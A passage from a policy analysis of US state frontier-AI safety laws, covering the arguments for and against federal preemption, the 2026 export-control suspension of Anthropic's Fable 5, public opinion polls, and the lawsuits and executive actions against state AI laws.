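Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence that state rules are getting stricter as later laws add to earlier ones. Illinois adopted the requirement less than a year after California dropped it from SB 53. Illinois also adopted New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Neither Illinois nor New York requires less than California on the main public duties, although New York left out whistleblower protection.

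New York's law is also weaker than the bill its legislature passed. In copying California's SB 53, Hochul's rewrite removed the release ban and cut the fines. But the final law is stricter than California's on deadlines and repeat violations, so the rewrite looks more like convergence on a common text than a race to the bottom. In a race to the bottom, New York would have undercut California to attract its developers. Illinois also copied SB 53, which gave it rules where it had none.

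Three states are a small sample, and all three have Democratic governors. White House pressure on states also makes it hard to tell why other states have not passed similar laws. A legislature might hold back to attract companies, to avoid a fight with Washington, or because few of its members care about the subject.

### The 40 percent estimate

Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, with about 20 percent of the population. Dougherty cites the estimate as support for calling the three states' laws a de facto national standard, but doesn't say how it was calculated or what the market includes.

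If the legislators meant spending on AI, the average resident of the three states would have to account for about 2.7 times as much as the average person elsewhere. That is possible, because business customers buy a lot of AI and these states have large technology and finance industries. But the estimate may instead reflect where AI companies are based. California has many AI companies, which would raise the figure even if their customers were elsewhere. Bradford's theory depends on where customers are, because a company can't move its market when it moves its offices.

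The three states' exact share of a developer's US sales hardly matters for disclosure rules. If the share were only 20 percent, a developer with $500 million in US sales would lose $100 million by leaving those states, far more than it would plausibly spend on publishing documents and filing reports. The share would matter more if the states adopted a rule that was expensive to follow.

Some critics object to California's rules because they reach the whole country. Reason calls this the "Sacramento Effect". R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* argues that all US technology companies are effectively subject to California's laws unless federal law preempts them. It incorrectly says that SB 53 gives state agencies broad authority to decide whether new AI products are safe. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with predictions that developers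 will leave the state. If they could escape California's rules by leaving, California could not impose those rules on the rest of the country.

### The race with China

Opponents of state AI laws also apply the logic of a race to the bottom to countries, arguing that the United States must keep its rules light or lose ground to China. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* called regulation like SB 1047 a threat to American "hegemony in the AI race". OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal rules that would preserve the country's lead. Andrews reports that Leading the Future said the RAISE Act, before Hochul's rewrite, would slow American progress and "open the door for China".

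The argument holds only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter, Chinese developers do not face similar burdens, and the delay harms the country more than the added safety benefits it.

The claim that state laws slow developers is weak for current laws, whose duties CSIS describes as light-touch. The Texas foundation and Leading the Future were attacking two more demanding bills that would have banned some model releases. The foundation also exaggerated when it complained that developers would have to guarantee "zero possibility" of hazardous capabilities, because the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed barred only unreasonable risks. SB 53 has no release ban, so anyone who applies the same argument to it needs to show how publishing a framework or reporting an incident delays a model.

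The premise about Chinese developers is partly true, but they do have to follow Chinese rules. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that China was regulating recommendation algorithms earlier and more strictly than the European Union was likely to. Those rules don't show that Chinese companies spend as much on preventing catastrophes, and a California effect is unlikely to even out the difference, because companies already make separate products for the Chinese market.

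Whether delays would do more harm than the laws do good depends on what a company is building. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who worked on SB 53, told The New Republic (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*) that some of the companies lobbying hardest against state laws, such as Meta, aren't focused on the AI that matters to national security. He gave endless feeds of AI-generated video as an example. His point is fair for entertainment products, but it doesn't address the concern about models with military or scientific uses. SB 53 could even help protect an American lead in those models, because it requires large developers to explain how they secure their weights against theft.

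The New Republic also accuses David Sacks of inconsistency for citing the AI race with China to oppose state regulation while pushing to loosen controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Selling China the hardware it needs to train models probably affects the race more than making OpenAI publish a safety framework does. Someone could still defend both positions by arguing that chip sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

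The China argument would be stronger against a law that delayed releases. If a state required a month of outside testing before every release, and developers chose to delay releases everywhere, not just in that state, foreign competitors could gain up to a month on each model. Legislators would have to weigh that delay against the dangers the testing might catch.

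## Whether Washington or the states should oversee frontier AI

Even if developers could follow every state law for free, people would still disagree about which government should oversee frontier AI. Some think only federal agencies are competent to do it, or that no state has the right to make rules that affect the whole country. Others trust the states more, or think states have to act because Congress has not.

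The debate combines three separate questions: who should regulate frontier AI, how strictly, and what should happen until Congress acts. For example, someone could want a strict federal licensing system and still want state laws to stand until Congress creates one.

### The case for federal responsibility

Most victims of a catastrophe could live outside the state that failed to prevent it, and only the national government answers to voters in every state.

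This supports a federal floor better than a federal ceiling. If states ignore harm to outsiders, their rules will be too weak, and Congress can fix that with a national minimum. A ceiling requires evidence that states will be too strict in ways that damage national security, perhaps by delaying a model the armed forces need. A state could pass a law that does this, but none of the three existing laws lets an official delay a release.

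Some of the work also requires information that states do not have. A tester checking whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon must know which of its answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. CAISI, the federal testing center, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. The three state laws do not set up a similar arrangement.

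Bullock makes a broader argument about capacity, in five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, governments will probably have to intervene in a serious way.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise, money and regulatory experience than any state, and it is the only government that can realistically be trusted with complex, high-stakes security projects.
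4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. Washington should therefore start building it now.

The third step is the easiest to attack, because the federal government's advantage is partly hypothetical. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticizes slow hiring and pay that tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that the government may not yet be able to evaluate frontier risks quickly or well enough. Bullock (2026) notes in a separate essay that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as CAISI.

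Bullock can reply that these weaknesses are the reason to start now. That is a good argument for funding CAISI, but it does not show that states should stop regulating in the meantime, and Bullock does not think they should. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy rules for now while building the government's ability to regulate later, and Bullock's shorter essay lists avoiding "premature and overbroad preemption" among the ways to keep options open.

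The argument about legitimacy applies whether or not states have the expertise to oversee frontier AI. Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, but a developer may respond to the law by changing its practices for customers in all 50 states, most of whom could not vote for those legislators. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans of its benefits.

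California can answer that it regulates only what companies offer to Californians, and that companies choose to do the same elsewhere. This argument is convincing for a published safety framework, since a reader in Ohio loses nothing when a developer posts one, but less convincing for a rule that slows releases. If the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts led a developer to postpone a model nationwide, people in other states would have to wait because of a law they could not vote on.

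### The case for state authority

Congress had not passed an equivalent of SB 53 by early December 2026. If the risks already exist, an imperfect state law may be better than nothing. State laws may make it easier for Congress to keep waiting, but they also seem to push it to act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to displace state AI laws, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a federal bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Congress's inaction is a reason for state laws only until Congress passes a law of its own.

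States can also try different rules and correct their mistakes, and Congress can learn from the results. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy" that have dropped the strictest ideas. For example, none of the newer bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

States can test a regulation only by enacting it. When a bill fails in the legislature or is vetoed, that shows politicians or companies would not accept it, but it doesn't show whether the bill would have prevented harm. The laws that did pass are so similar that they test roughly one approach, and catastrophes are rare enough that nobody could tell from a few years without one which law worked best.

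Lawmakers can learn smaller lessons from state laws, such as whether a definition works. According to Bullock, the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. SB 53 had been in force for only five months, which limits how far supporters of state laws could call its text tested. A month later, the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in the law's definition of an incident. If Congress had copied the definition in June, it would have copied the gap too, and if it had also blocked state laws, California could not have fixed its own version.

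Bullock worries most that a federal framework suited to the models of 2026 could remain in place long after it had become inadequate, because federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, including any that states would otherwise have passed from 2027 to 2029.

A three-year limit reduces this risk, and a federal agency with rulemaking power could update many requirements without a new statute. State laws can become outdated too. California, for example, needs another bill to change its computing threshold. But an agency can make rules only on subjects Congress has assigned to it, and courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. If a new danger fell outside a federal statute that also barred state action, neither the agency nor the states could regulate it until Congress passed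 another law.

States also have long experience policing unsafe products and deceptive businesses. Bullock thinks it would be foolish to assume that AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, will cause no local harms that states need to address. In Texas, members of both parties have defended this role for states, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

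Suing a company for deceiving customers is very different from judging whether a model can break into a power grid, and an attorney general usually acts after the harm is done. But a state can still use ordinary legal powers to get information that matters for catastrophic risk. Attorney General Bonta, for example, did not need classified knowledge to subpoena OpenAI about its losses of control.

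### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, the federal government showed how it might use its own powers. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The company then released two more powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its AI models. The department relied on export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that nobody had enforced such controls on access to an AI model before. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

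Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's concern as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company called the method narrow and said it had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

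Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and its legal basis looked doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from every country. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because a person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights or code. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had written that the department's authority was plausible, but he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

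The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026). S&P Global (2026) called the reversal partial. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules.

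Bullock takes the episode as proof that, without new legislation, federal agencies will handle frontier risks haphazardly and on doubtful legal grounds. The evidence mostly supports him. The department published no standard and gave no warning or chance to respond before it effectively withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

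The episode also weakens the claim that federal oversight is more legitimate than state oversight. Americans in all 50 states lost access to a model even though Congress had not voted on whether officials could switch one off, so Frazier's complaint about state laws applies at least as well to this letter.

A new statute might not prevent a repeat. The Commerce Department already had an export control law, and seems to have stretched it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. To protect companies from favoritism, Congress would have to set limits that a judge could enforce quickly.

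The episode is weaker support for state oversight, because no state law could have stopped Fable's release if it was dangerous, or restored access if it was safe. The federal government could act within hours, which might be essential in a real emergency.

Kessler pointed to a June executive order as the framework for future releases. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that framework. After what happened in June, developers may not regard the arrangement as voluntary.

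### The Illinois audits

The Illinois legislature passed a law with deadlines and penalties but gave no agency clear power to define what a good audit is.

Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but sees the state's limited capacity as the problem. In his view, Springfield "on its best day" has only a small fraction of the federal government's ability to run a complex regulatory program across state lines. The federal draft would have let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licenses and set minimum requirements for their work.

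The lack of rulemaking power doesn't come from Illinois being a state, since its legislature could give an agency that power by amending the Act, as New York's legislature did for its own regulator. Hiring people who can write good rules for auditing frontier developers would be harder for a state. Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator could use its powers over California companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could, partly because of constitutional limits on states.

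The federal government has more capacity than the states, but it has not mandated any audits. Without the Illinois system, there may be no audits at all in 2028, and the first reports will at least show which phrases in the Act are too vague.

### Positions that merge the questions

If federal agencies are better at testing models for national security risks, Congress should fund them to do it. That is not a reason for states to stop requiring safety frameworks, because publishing one does not interfere with CAISI's work. The case for immediately blocking state laws needs a further argument, such as the cost of complying with several of them.

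The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, before Congress had passed a national law to replace them. This timing suggests that it wanted more than for Washington to take the lead. According to CSIS, the administration's March 2026 recommendations to Congress called for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state laws.

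In March 2025, OpenAI asked for protection from state rules in return for voluntary federal reviews. This merged two separate questions, because someone could agree that federal experts should review models and still want the reviews to be compulsory. Leading the Future's call for light regulation under a single federal framework has the same weakness, since a single framework can be strict. OpenAI's 2026 position separates the questions better, because OpenAI accepts matching state laws while Congress is deadlocked.

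Supporters of state laws also merge the question of who should regulate AI with the question of how strict the rules should be. Many defend state authority because states currently regulate AI more strictly than Congress does. Bullock expects that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the federal draft, or at least stay neutral, if it clearly displaced only the three frontier laws. If he is right, most of the draft's critics in that community care more about how strict and broad the rules are than about who makes them.

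In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress to leave state laws alone unless a "rigorous" federal law replaced them. That position depends on what counts as rigorous, and the company's leaked draft bill suggested a lower standard than its critics had expected.

### Public opinion

Both sides cite polls, several of them from groups with a stake in the answer. TechNet, an industry group, published the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank critical of preemption, conducted its *Poll* with YouGov. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. More neutral questions appear in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and in two Fox News polls, which Balara describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and *Voters see AI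 regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Prefer "a single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own", even if neither is exactly right? | National 71%, states 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | American voters, number not stated | Support or oppose Congress using "a military spending bill" to block states from regulating AI? | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% |
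| Fox News, reported by Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead" on regulating AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Fox News, reported by Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (Each rated separately) | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
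| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Bar states from regulating AI, let them regulate until Congress passes a law, or let them set their own rules indefinitely? | Until Congress acts 50%, indefinitely 20%, bar states 16%, unsure 14% |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a voter could prefer one national policy and still oppose blocking state laws before there is one. TechNet asked only which policy voters wanted in the end, and did not offer "both" or "unsure" as answers. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media is an advocacy group that opposed the ban.

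TechNet also asked its main question twice, and support for a national policy rose to 75 percent after respondents had answered questions that mostly presented arguments for such a policy. The increase shows that the arguments persuaded a few people who heard little from the other side. TechNet also says in its summary that 68 percent think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but it had asked about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state to set.

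The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking separately who should regulate and what should happen in the meantime. It combines the first two answers to conclude that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But the 50 percent who chose "until Congress acts" accept that a federal law could end that authority. Together with those who would bar states from regulating now, they make up 66 percent who would let Washington take over eventually. The survey used an opt-in online panel and ended the day before the Fable shutdown, so the answers do not reflect that event.

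Small changes in question wording matter because many people have no firm view. A third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure who should lead. The December Fox News poll split the federal government into two answers, Congress and the president, which together had 35 percent. States seemed to be slightly ahead of Congress alone.

Americans agree more about how strictly to regulate AI than about who should do it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. When asked to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33 percent included a new federal agency. A law that required outside experts to examine models could satisfy many of these respondents, whether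 Congress or a state passed it.

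## Attempts to block state laws without replacing them

Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to block them without first agreeing on a national rule to replace them. They have tried a moratorium in Congress, an executive order, pressure on state legislators, and lawsuits. Congress can displace state law, and a court can strike down a law that violates the Constitution. A president can do neither alone, but can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, threaten to withhold federal money, and have aides call state legislators.

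### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. None of the three frontier laws existed yet. SB 53 was still before the California Legislature, and New York's legislators had not passed the RAISE Act. The moratorium would have made both unenforceable until 2035, and the bill imposed no federal safety duties on AI developers.

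Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. However, the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that do not affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the ban to funding, so that a state would have had to pause its AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new money. The money was to go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays to extend internet service and which S&P Global values at $42.45 billion. Critics argued that Cruz's wording also endangered BEAD grants that states had already won.

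The moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in a New York Times essay in June 2025, calling a ten-year ban too blunt and proposing a national transparency standard.

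State officials supplied much of the opposition. EPIC, a privacy organization, counts 40 attorneys general, hundreds of legislators and hundreds of public interest groups against the ban. The attorneys general included Phil Weiser of Colorado, though his state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the ban. PBS notes that many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also objected, although Cruz blamed the resistance on Newsom and "radical left-wing groups."

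Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had doubts from the start. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and IAPP quotes her as saying that "in Tennessee, we need those protections." She and Cruz negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium that would have spared some state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

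The Senate adopted that amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. The margin, which opponents of preemption often cite, overstates how many senators agreed with them. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed and its defeat was certain. But the vote does show that Republican leaders could not unite their party behind a ban that, as Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media put it, offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

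If the moratorium had passed, states might have challenged it in court. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic that Congress typically preempts state law as part of a comprehensive regulatory scheme, and that a ban with nothing in its place would raise a legal question. The Supreme Court gave him some support in Murphy v. NCAA (2018), when it held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws and must regulate private parties instead. But giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules counts as regulating private parties, so careful drafting would probably have solved the problem. Congress has barred most state taxes on internet access since 1998, for example, without creating a federal tax to replace them.

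### The defense bill

The companies kept lobbying after the Senate vote. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, Bloomberg Government reported. In the fall, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes this bill every year, so members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept it for the sake of the rest.

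The New Republic describes the proposal as another ten-year ban. It failed before either chamber voted on it, so there is no roll-call record of who would have supported it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for the language. Wiener compared the campaign to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back."

### The executive order of December 2025

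President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, days after that failure. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes one. According to The New Republic, a draft had called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The final version names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, although Sacks and other officials suggested that California, New York and Illinois were also main targets.

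The order did not cancel any state law, because a president has no power to do that. The Constitution, treaties and federal statutes override conflicting state law. An agency's regulation can too, but only if Congress has given the agency that authority. An executive order directs federal officials in using the powers they already have. Companies therefore still have to obey state AI laws unless a legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down, as Schmidt explains in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

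The table lists what Trump told each agency to do and what had come of it by early December 2026.

| Part of the order | Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3: Justice Department | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado and filed a brief supporting xAI in Minnesota |
| Section 4: Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no list appears to have followed |
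| Section 5(a): Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no condition issued |
| Section 5(b): all agencies | Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None | No known case of withheld money |
| Section 6: Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock not started |
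| Section 7: Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter a model's truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement in July 2026 |
| Section 8: White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Four-page framework on March 20, 2026 |

The missing Commerce list has held up several other parts of the order. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) confirmed in late April that the department had not announced the list, although some websites date its release to March. Without a list, no state is formally ineligible for broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no deadline to begin its proceeding.

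The FCC proceeding is the part of the order most relevant to SB 53, since a federal disclosure standard could replace the state's requirements for frameworks and reports. But the FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. Its main statute covers communication by wire and radio, and a court might well decide that this doesn't include a company's safety framework.

The law firm Baker Botts expected the Commerce Department to identify state laws before the task force challenged them. But the order does not require that sequence, and Justice Department lawyers joined the Colorado case without waiting for Commerce's list. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI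 misuse*). It is unclear how the new group relates to the one Trump created to fight state laws.

### The broadband threat

States plan to spend only about half of the BEAD money on building networks, which leaves roughly $21 billion. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny the rest to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law limits what he can do, because Congress appropriated the money in 2021 with its own conditions, and a president cannot add a new one unless the statute allows it. A state that lost its share would have good reason to sue.

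The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the program, has kept postponing the decision. In February 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that states would keep the leftover money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. The following month NTIA delayed its guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency wanted more time to review comments.

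The notice NTIA finally issued on September 3 dealt only with homes and businesses that the program had missed. A spokesperson said guidance on other uses would come after the agency knew the cost of connecting those locations. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) describes a process of up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 days for bidding and another 90 for federal review. If each step took its full time, the process would end in June 2027.

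The extra connections will also shrink the amount the administration can threaten to withhold. One outside estimate puts their cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, or up to 44 percent of the leftover money. Senators from both parties are pressing the Commerce Department in a letter to release the guidance, as Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy signed it, so withholding the money could anger the president's own party.

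### The FTC's theory and the carve-outs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In a July proposal, it argued that a state could force an AI company to deceive its customers. If a state required a model to change accurate answers to avoid discriminatory results, customers who expected accuracy would be misled, in violation of the federal law. The FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example and argued that federal rules implicitly override such a state law where the two conflict.

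Colorado had repealed that act two months earlier. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also argues that the commission has no power to preempt state AI laws when Congress has not done so. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency plans to enforce its own statute, and a judge would not have to accept the agency's reading of it. The theory also has little bearing on the frontier laws. SB 53 requires a company to publish documents about its models but does not regulate the models' answers.

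Trump listed some subjects that federal legislation should leave to the states, including child safety, most rules on data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the order's recommendation to Congress, though summaries often present them as limits on the whole order. The Justice Department can still challenge a child safety law in court, and the Commerce Department can put one on its list.

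Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, shows why the limit matters. xAI sued to block the law on July 29, 2026, three days before it took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI, citing Trump's order. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department objected that the law was so broad it would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also warned states against measures that "hinder American national and economic security". The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

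### Pressure on state legislatures

The White House has had more success with phone calls than with the order's formal procedures. In Tennessee, Republican State Senator Ken Yager introduced SB 2171, which combined protections for children who use chatbots with rules for frontier developers much like California's. The bill would have required developers to publish detailed safety plans, disclose risks before releasing a model, and report to the state attorney general every quarter.

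On March 24, 2026, Yager promoted the bill to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two weeks later he presented an amendment that removed the frontier provisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he told the committee the White House had called that morning and that the amendment was its suggestion. He said the bill would no longer regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and would cover only chatbots.

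NetChoice had also opposed the frontier provisions. It cited the White House's March framework, under which states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The framework is only a proposal to Congress, but a lobbyist could use it to tell Republican legislators that their bill conflicted with the president's policy. Even the narrower bill failed, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on April 24.

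Yager's account is the clearest evidence that federal pressure weakened a state transparency bill, because he sponsored the bill and gave the account on the day he changed it. The evidence from other states is less direct. Nebraska legislators also narrowed a frontier bill to chatbots, and bills in Florida and Utah stalled. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* links all these outcomes to federal pressure, but most state bills fail anyway, and industry groups were also lobbying against many of them.

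In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. The warning mattered even though the Commerce Department had not issued a funding condition and Lutnick had said states would keep the money. Legislators deciding in April could not be sure the department would never act, and $900 million was a lot to risk on one bill. The threat also caused resentment, with one Missouri Republican telling The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that it "makes me want to push back even harder."

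The same pressure had little effect in states run by Democrats. Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, told the Associated Press (via ABC News), "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Nearly all the Republicans in the legislature also voted for the bill. They had less to fear from the White House than Yager did, because a Democratic governor would decide whether to sign it.

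Tech Policy Press found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, and suggested that federal efforts may have reduced the number of states acting without greatly reducing the number of laws. For frontier transparency, the most important result was probably that Tennessee did not enact a law like SB 53. It would have been the first Republican-led state to do so, which would have made it harder to portray the approach as a project of California and New York.

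### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024, and it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. It did not address catastrophic risk.

xAI sued to stop it on April 9. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) lists four constitutional grounds: free speech, due process, equal protection and interstate commerce. The company argued, among other things, that it would have to redesign its models' outputs to reflect the state's views. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law.

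The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups defined by race or sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not apply to SB 53, which has no rules about race, sex or discrimination.

Three days later a magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The parties had asked for a pause because the legislature was considering a replacement, and Attorney General Weiser agreed to it. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars Weiser from investigating or punishing any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

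Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. EPIC thinks xAI may have little left to sue over, because the new law removes many of the provisions the company had challenged.

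The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. The judge's order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules under the law to request an injunction, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) incorrectly lists the deadline as June 11, 2026. Weiser has until January 1 to adopt the rules, so xAI could file as late as January 29, and enforcement would stay paused until two weeks after the court ruled.

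The lawsuit was only one cause of the repeal. Polis had criticized the 2024 law on the day he signed it, a working group he formed had been preparing changes, and industry had lobbied against it for two years. The suit added urgency because the state faced a June start date and a court fight with the federal government over a law that its own governor disliked. California would be harder to pressure because Newsom supports SB 53 and presented it as a model for the country.

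### The dormant Commerce Clause

xAI's interstate commerce claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the legal argument that could most directly threaten the frontier laws. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits what states can do when Congress has been silent, or "dormant". Above all, a state may not favor its own businesses over those from elsewhere. Even a law that treats everyone alike can fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test that the Supreme Court set out in Pike v. Bruce Church (1970).

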